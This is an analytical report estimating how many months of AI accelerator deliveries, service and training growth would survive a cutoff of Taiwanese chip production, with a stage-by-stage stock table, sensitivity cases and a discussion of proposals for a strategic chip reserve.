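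Limited packaging capacity would reduce that sharply, since companies other than TSMC could package at most about 0.4 million H100e a month, or 11% of current supply. The surviving share of supply would be close to zero at first and perhaps a tenth once those companies had adapted their lines. Chinese factories would add about 2%, mostly for Chinese users.

Even if a tenth of the chip supply survived the cutoff, a buffer would last only a little longer. One that covered six months of planned deliveries would last just under seven months if those deliveries were flat, and the gain would be smaller if they were planned to grow.

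Samsung and Intel could make accelerator dies only after designers had adapted the dies to the two companies' manufacturing, which takes years according to *TSMC Risk*, an early 2026 Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Few designers had started. Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, had no customer until Tesla signed a contract in July 2025, according to Mickle. Nvidia had invested $5 billion in Intel and agreed to work with it on AI chips, and Apple was evaluating Intel's manufacturing.

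Accelerator designers would also have to compete for this capacity. Bloomberg Economics cites an estimate that smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80%, so phone makers would want every advanced wafer Samsung could sell. PC makers would turn to Intel. AI companies could probably outbid both, since accelerators earn far more per wafer than phone processors, but existing contracts and governments might prevent them from taking all the capacity.

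### How long new factories take

TSMC's C. C. Wei said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but Wei expected the money to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, according to remarks quoted by Stratechery.

Recent American fabs have taken longer. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and reached volume production about three and a half years later. Intel's newest Arizona fab took about four years, from September 2021 to late 2025. Samsung's Texas plant is a poor guide to construction speed because it lacked customers for so long.

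A fab started on the day of a cutoff in December 2026 would therefore reach volume production between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. The earlier date assumes Wei's fastest schedule, and the later one assumes the fab takes as long as Intel's. Governments could speed up construction by waiving permits and paying for work around the clock. But toolmakers would have orders from everyone at once, and most of TSMC's experienced engineers are in Taiwan.

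Factories already under construction would be ready sooner, but TSMC's target dates for Arizona (2027 for 3 nm wafers, before 2029 for packaging) depend on help from a working headquarters in Taiwan. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) judged that the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. This is the opinion of two policy researchers, but it fits the construction times.

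The size of the new factories matters as much as when they start production. TSMC says the Arizona campus will eventually make tens of thousands of wafers a month. That could be from a fraction of what accelerators used in late 2026 to somewhat more than all of it, and planned demand would have grown several-fold by then. Deliveries would resume with the first American accelerators, long before supply returned to the path it was on before the cutoff.

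Other estimates of the recovery time range even more widely. The online forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* relays two of them. One is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, which seems too short if it has to include building fabs. The other is that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, which would require most of the industry outside Taiwan to fail too.

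Ben Thompson thinks commercial pressure is more likely than fear of war to produce a second source of chips. Setting aside the risk of an invasion, he argues that TSMC has invested too cautiously, leaving its customers short of chips. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips was rising sharply. If customers paid to make Samsung or Intel a real competitor, they would also gain protection against losing supply from Taiwan. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey, quoted by Mickle, says one reason they haven't paid for that protection for its own sake is that executives expect a cutoff to hurt their competitors just as badly.

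### Whether China would overtake the United States

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would end the West's access to new AI chips. They expect China to suffer much less because it has been investing heavily in its own factories, and they think it could gain a decisive advantage in AI. They don't model this or say how long China would take to gain that advantage.

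The first step of the argument is nearly right, given how little production would survive. The second depends on how long the gap lasts, because the United States would start with far more chips. If the United States has 72% of the extrapolated delivered stock at the end of 2026 and China has 10%, the United States would hold about 35 million H100e and China about 5 million. China's 2026 production is about 0.9 million. If American supply stayed at zero, China would need a little over four years to catch up if its production doubled every year, or just under three if it tripled.

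Those growth rates are assumptions, and war would make them harder to achieve. Nearly a third of the Ascend chips expected in 2026 use stockpiled foreign memory, and Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would leave China's own manufacturers 30% short of chips. Meanwhile, American chips would wear out, and attacks on data centres could destroy some. On these figures, a Chinese lead within a year or two seems unlikely, but becomes plausible if American factories need until 2030.

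*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests instead that the American advantage might survive a war, because China also relies on chips made in Taiwan and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips. The post is, by its own account, mostly speculation, and it calls for proper modelling of how quickly each country could expand production. It also notes that prominent AI forecasts tend to ignore the possibility of a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI.

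### How much AI progress would slow

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) comes closest to a quantitative forecast. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

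In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Once the algorithms have adjusted to a new pace of compute growth, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that pace, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. They did not model a cutoff, which would bring a much sharper and earlier slowdown.

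Their equation for algorithms makes it possible to estimate what would happen if experimental compute stopped growing altogether. If A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E stays fixed after the cutoff, the solution is

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

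where g is the growth rate on the day of the cutoff. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, so g is 1.25. With β = 1, an assumed value, algorithms would need two years to make one normal year's progress and nine years to make two. With β = 0.5, they would need 1.4 years and four years. Progress would continue on existing chips, but more and more slowly.

The opposing view is that better algorithms could sustain AI progress for years. Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, starts from an estimate in the forecast *AI 2027* that about half of past progress came from improved algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate without new chips, AI would advance about half as fast as before. The disagreement is therefore over whether algorithms can keep improving at that rate when the number of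 experiments stops growing.

The evidence on this is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as their model requires. The test compared language models built with the same algorithms, so it can't show how much algorithmic progress depends on experiments. They also assumed that compute is the only bottleneck, which rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more chips.

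In an appendix they add researchers' labour as a second input, so that algorithms could keep improving at a steady rate if the labour supply kept growing. AI agents could provide much of that labour. But after a cutoff the agents would run on the same fixed stock of chips as the experiments, so their numbers could grow only if each agent needed less computing or developers diverted chips from other uses.

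## An estimate in months, stage by stage

New factories would need at least two years to start replacing Taiwan's output. If the cutoff had come on September 30, 2026, existing stocks would have been enough to deploy new accelerators on schedule and meet all demand for AI services for about three months. The largest training runs could have kept growing for about seven months. These central estimates come from adding up what was usable at each stage of the supply chain.

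TSMC and Nvidia have both published accounts for quarters that ended on or near that date. World sales data are complete only to the end of 2025, so the size of the stock is extrapolated from there at 2.5-fold growth a year. This gives 39 million H100e delivered by September 30, with sales of about 3 million a month on that day.

The starting point may be slightly low. Epoch AI's rounded totals imply sales of 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, but the figures for five designers in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to 4.5 million, including 2.96 million from Nvidia. The difference largely cancels out when the results are expressed in months.

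### What each stage holds

Access share is the part of a stock that owners could still reach. Figures in brackets are the range used in the low and high cases.

| Stage | Million H100e | Access share, ports closed | Access share, ports open | Time until usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating stock | 31 (25–35) | 100% | 100% | None |
| Delivered, not running | 8 (4.2–14) | 80% (60–95%) | 100% | Up to 3 months |
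| Finished, unsold | 1.6 (1.0–2.7) | 50% (25–75%) | 100% | About 3 months |
| Final assembly and testing | 1.4 | 0% | 50% (0–100%) | 3 to 4 months, perhaps longer |
| On the packaging line | 4.1 | 0% | 0% | Never, without TSMC |
| Die bank and loose dies | 1.4 | 0% | 0% at first | Once another company can package them |
| Wafers in fabs | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | Never, without TSMC |

The first two rows depend on how long a chip takes to go from sale to operation. The central case assumes three months, with a range of six weeks to six months. Some customers are clearly fast. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius in the same quarter that Nvidia began shipping them. But the first racks of a new generation probably get more attention than later ones. The investor Tomasz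 Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on chips sitting in inventory because no powered building is ready for them.

The access shares are the weakest figures in the table. No public data show how many sold accelerators are in Taiwanese server plants on a given day, or how much of Nvidia's finished stock is on the island, so the 80% and 50% are guesses. The 100% for the ports-open variant also depends on Taiwan's makers of boards, cables and cooling parts continuing to work, as they would in the reference cutoff but perhaps not after a large earthquake.

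The central figure for finished goods is Nvidia's 0.9 months of sales, which includes some other products but leaves out other designers' unsold chips. The high figure assumes that every designer holds as many months of finished goods as Nvidia.

Multiplying the cycle times from the production data by an output of 3 million H100e a month (Little's law) gives the stock in the unfinished stages. Adding finished goods brings the total to about 19 million unsold H100e. Owners could use about 2.3 million of that with the ports open and 0.8 million with the ports closed.

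### Avoiding double counting

The 8 million H100e delivered but not running already include the accelerators held by server makers such as Foxconn and Wistron, so their inventory should not be added to the total. TSMC's 82 days of inventory is mostly the monetary value of the same unfinished wafers already estimated in H100e with Little's law, and only the physical count belongs in the total. Nvidia's work in process should also be left out because it consists largely of the loose dies and half-packaged accelerators already in the table.

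According to Insider, Nvidia's customers owed it $81 billion in October 2026, or about two months of revenue. These unpaid bills don't represent additional chips, because the goods have already left Nvidia and so are included in the sales figures.

Some accelerators in the "final assembly and testing" row may also be counted among Nvidia's finished goods, because Epoch AI's assumed eight weeks for packaging, assembly and testing run until the sale. This overlap is hard to remove, but leaving the row out altogether would reduce the estimated months of deliveries by about a week.

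### The scarcest part sets the output

In the Ford model, the scarcest part limits output. For accelerators, with every quantity in H100e a month, that means

output = min(logic dies, HBM, packaging)

Outside Taiwan, Arizona could supply dies for at most 1.1 million AI chips, and there is packaging capacity for at most 0.4 million. South Korea's memory makers could supply HBM for at least 1.5 million at September's rate of production. Each chip needs all three, so packaging limits output to 0.4 million, far less than the lost supply.

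Even that minimum applies only to older designs. Vera Rubin's minimum is zero because it needs 3 nm wafers, which Arizona doesn't make yet. Nvidia is expanding advanced packaging with both Amkor and SPIL, but SPIL is a Taiwanese company with its main plants in Taiwan.

The loose dies alone would keep the surviving packaging lines full for three and a half months, so dies from Arizona would add nothing to output during that time. The buffer would run out before outside packagers could adapt their lines, so the central case assumes no surviving output.

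### Low, central and high cases

To measure months of deliveries, this estimate counts a machine as delivered when it starts work, because many of the waiting machines have already reached a data centre. With a three-month lag, the machines due to start work on September 30 were sold at the end of June, when sales were about 2.4 million H100e a month, so that is the planned rate. The low case uses a shorter lag, which gives 2.6 million a month, and the high case uses a longer lag, which gives 1.9 million.

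| Input | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from sale to operation | 6 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |
| Demand on the first day, as a share of usable capacity | 110% | 100% | 90% |
| Growth in computing needed, per year | 4.6-fold | 4-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Chips lost per year | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Growth of the largest training run, per year | 6-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| Share of its developer's fleet that the run could take | 30% | 50% | 80% |

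With the ports open, the central buffer is 8 + 1.6 + 0.7 = 10.3 million H100e, and the planned rate is 28.8 million a year, growing 2.5-fold. The exponential formula gives

T = ln(1 + 0.92 × 10.3/28.8) / 0.92 = 0.31 years, or 3.7 months

Estimating months of service requires two more assumptions. The usage data suggest that, after software gains, the computing needed grows between 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold a year. The central case assumes fourfold growth, close to Epoch AI's figure of 4.1-fold a year for the total memory bandwidth of AI chips. It also counts each waiting H100e as 1.5 running ones, because newer machines do more inference per H100e. If inference capacity grows fourfold while computing power grows 2.5-fold, each 1% of added computing power brings about 1.5% more capacity. The waiting machines then increase the capacity of the operating stock by half.

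The central case also assumes that no usable capacity stands idle on the first day. Rising rents for old chips support this, and so does a remark from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, in April 2026. He said that Amazon had nearly sold out access to its Trainium2 chips, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. So

T = ln(1.5/1) / (ln 4 + 0.05) = 0.28 years, or 3.4 months

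Training growth depends on one developer's fleet. If OpenAI's fleet was quadrupling in 2026, it had about 4.9 million H100e at the end of September. A training run on the fivefold trend would have needed about 1.2 million of those for 90 days, or 24% of the fleet. In the central case, the run can expand to half the fleet, which is all of OpenAI's research and development share, and OpenAI receives its proportional share of the waiting machines. The formula gives ln(0.5 × 1.33/0.24) / (ln 5 + 0.05) = 0.61 years, or 7.4 months. The run's starting share of the fleet depends on the trend, so it is 29% in the low case and 18% in the high case.

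| Months | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, ports closed | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Deliveries, ports open | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Service, ports closed | 0.1 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Service, ports open | 0.8 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Training growth, ports closed | 0.7 | 6.8 | 17 |
| Training growth, ports open | 1.1 | 7.4 | 17 |

The low case sets every input to its least favourable value, and the high case sets every input to its most favourable. The true answer is therefore likely to fall well inside the range, which is not a confidence interval.

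Using December 31, 2025, as the reference date tests how much the extrapolation matters. With Voronoi's sales figures for that quarter and all other assumptions unchanged, deliveries would have lasted 4.1 months with the ports open. This is a little longer mainly because Nvidia then held finished goods worth 1.5 months of sales instead of 0.9.

Service lasts about as long as deliveries because the fleet has no spare capacity. New hardware had been arriving about as fast as users needed it, so a shortage begins roughly when the planned additions stop. One month into the shortage, the fleet could meet about 89% of demand, and after six months about half.

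Service and training growth can both last as long as estimated only if neither takes more than its share of the waiting machines. If OpenAI used all its new machines to serve users, training growth would last 5.3 months instead of 7.4.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the central case with the ports open. Where a row lists two values, the results are in the same order.

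| Change | Deliveries | Service | Training growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Owners lose half of the waiting machines | 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Sale to operation takes 6 weeks / 6 months | 2.3 / 6.6 | 2.1 / 5.7 | 6.5 / 8.9 |
| Demand grows 15-fold / 5-fold, instead of 10-fold | 3.7 | 2.6 / 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold / 5-fold, instead of 2.5-fold | 3.7 | 2.5 / 6.5 | 7.4 |
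| Chip losses are 20% / 2% a year, instead of 5% | 3.7 | 3.1 / 3.5 | 6.8 / 7.5 |
| A tenth of output survives from the first day | 4.1 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Developers move half of their research chips to users | 3.7 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Developers move half of their users' chips to research | 3.7 | 0 | 10.3 |

For deliveries, the number of machines already sold but not yet running matters most. It could also be measured fairly easily, since cloud companies know what is in their own warehouses. Chip losses and surviving output hardly matter over a few months, but they would matter much more in the second and third years, when a tenth of normal output could be the only source of new machines.

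For service, demand growth and efficiency growth have equal and opposite effects, and moving research chips to users has about the same effect as halving the growth rate. The last two rows apply to a developer that divides its fleet evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI did in 2025. A company that only serves other people's models has no research chips to move.

Losing access to running machines would be worse than losing the same percentage of waiting ones. If a cloud provider withdrew a fifth of a developer's machines, both running and waiting, at the end of a contract, the developer's service would last 1.5 months instead of 3.4, and its training growth would last 5.8 months instead of 7.4. The world's total stock would stay the same, since the machines would be available to whoever received them next.

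Rationing adds more months than any plausible change in pipeline size. If higher prices cut demand by a fifth at the start, service would last 5.2 months. If providers also got 50% more work from the same chips by spreading it evenly over the day, and developers moved half of their research chips to serving users, service would last almost exactly a year. The two demand-side figures are assumptions, and providers had already begun to use these measures in 2026, so service would probably last less than a year.

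How long training runs could keep growing depends heavily on their duration, location and size. Developers could extend growth by another five months by training for 180 days instead of 90. But if a run had to fit inside one site, growth would stop much sooner. Colossus 2 is due to reach about 1.4 million H100e, and a run that started at 1.2 million would outgrow it in little more than a month. If the largest run were only half as big as the trend implies, growth could continue five months longer.

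### If users accepted today's service

These results all assume that demand keeps growing. If demand instead stayed at its level on the day of the cutoff, only chip failures would reduce the margin. With the ports open, the stock would last eight years at losses of 5% a year, four years at 10% and two years at 20%. With the ports closed, it would last six years, three years and 18 months at the same loss rates.

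Assuming steady losses is a simplification, because chips bought together tend to wear out together. About 23 million of the 39 million H100e delivered by September 2026 had been sold in the previous 12 months. If chips last three to six years, most of those 23 million would fail or become uneconomic between 2029 and 2032. The first replacement fabs would start volume production at about the same time or a little earlier. An AI industry that stopped growing could therefore probably keep its services running until replacements arrived, though perhaps with little margin.

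If software efficiency kept improving 2.5-fold a year, providers could run today's service on 40% of the same chips after one year and use the rest for new customers. Epoch AI argues that everyday users who move to smaller models in a shortage need not lose capability, because small models soon match the performance of today's best. That holds as long as efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, which is doubtful if developers have no new chips for experiments.

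The range from three months to several years therefore depends mostly on what level of service users are assumed to be owed. A company that has promised investors fourfold growth would run short of chips before the end of the year. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters might not notice the cutoff for years, provided its supplier did not give the hospital's capacity to a higher-paying customer.

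### What a larger buffer would cost

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, or about $36 billion a month, so a reserve covering one month of those sales would cost about $36 billion. Some of that would be for networking equipment, since computing hardware made up 84% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the first nine months of its previous financial year, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia supplies around 60% of the world's new AI computing power, so a month of deliveries from all designers, about 3 million H100e, would cost around $60 billion at Nvidia's prices. The reserve would cost less if it included TPUs, which Google buys at much lower prices.

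For that $60 billion, the central case would gain about four weeks of deliveries, three weeks of service and two weeks of training growth. The extra machines add fewer weeks of service than of deliveries because demand is growing so fast by the time they come into use.

The reserve would also shrink relative to the industry. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, a stock that covered a month when it was filled would a year later cover only about 12 days. Keeping it at one month would mean buying more chips every quarter, at rising prices. Blackwood reports that Nvidia expected total revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, which would put a month of data-centre sales at about $40 billion. Nvidia estimates that 1.5 million later-generation GPUs at a campus in Ohio would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 each.

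Stored accelerators also lose value. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a buyer could replace a $36 billion reserve a year later for about $28 billion, a loss of $8 billion before storage or interest. Stored chips may not lose value this way in a shortage. While H100 rents were rising in early 2026, a stored H100 would have held its value but earned no rent.

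That lost use is probably the larger drawback while chips are scarce. An accelerator that a company installs today serves users now and is still there after a cutoff, while one in storage goes unused until then. Filling a reserve in 2026 would also have taken machines from other buyers, and TSMC was already checking that its customers weren't stockpiling.

A reserve of unpackaged dies would be far cheaper. With a wafer price of $20,000, 64 dies per wafer and a yield of 70%, each good die costs about $450 to make. Dies for 3 million H100e, a month of world deliveries, would cost roughly $1.1 billion. The HBM would cost much more, and both would have to be stored outside Taiwan. However, the packaging companies outside TSMC can handle only 0.4 million H100e a month, so they would need seven and a half months to turn those dies into accelerators. Packaging lines outside Taiwan would therefore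 protect a buyer more than another store of chips that only TSMC can package.

### Proposals for a chip reserve

Several American policy writers have proposed a public reserve of chips, though none focuses mainly on AI accelerators. After the 2021 chip shortage, Nadaner and Gray proposed one in *Taking Stock of Semiconductors*, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency store of oil. They argued that a stockpile steadies markets and strengthens a country's position in a crisis just by existing, but conceded that American stockpiles have a mixed record. The one the government created for protective medical equipment after the September 11 attacks was nearly empty when Covid-19 arrived.

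The usual objection to stockpiling chips is that they are too varied to store like oil. A barrel of crude can go to many refineries, but a car's brake controller can't replace a phone's radio chip. Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) accepts this objection for chips in general and favors a more limited, "smart" stockpile, which it says could also make the chip market more liquid. *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group*, a memo by Newkirk (2025) for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes reducing the variety through a common design standard and a group of buyers who would use it, so that a reserve could hold parts that many companies can use.

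Variety is less of a problem for a reserve of accelerators, because a handful of chip models supply most of the world's AI computing power, but age is a bigger problem. Many of the simple chips in cars sell for a decade or longer, so a reserve can sell its old stock to manufacturers and buy fresh parts without losing much. A government that did the same with accelerators would lose money each time, because newer models would have come out. It could lose less by selling after six months instead of several years, but the reserve would then do little more than delay delivery to the people who had ordered the chips.

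The government would also have to decide who gets the chips in an emergency. A few companies could absorb the whole reserve in weeks, whereas oil from a public reserve is spread across many users. Without rules agreed beforehand, the chips might go to the highest bidder, probably a developer that already has one of the largest fleets.

Old machines could provide a small reserve at much lower cost. Accelerators sold in 2022 and 2023 amount to about 1.6 million H100e, or roughly half a month of deliveries at the September 2026 rate. Owners who need the power for newer chips could store the old ones instead of scrapping them. The stored machines would use more electricity per unit of work than new ones and would be useful only in halls with spare power. But their owners have already paid for them, and storing them would not reduce the supply of new chips.
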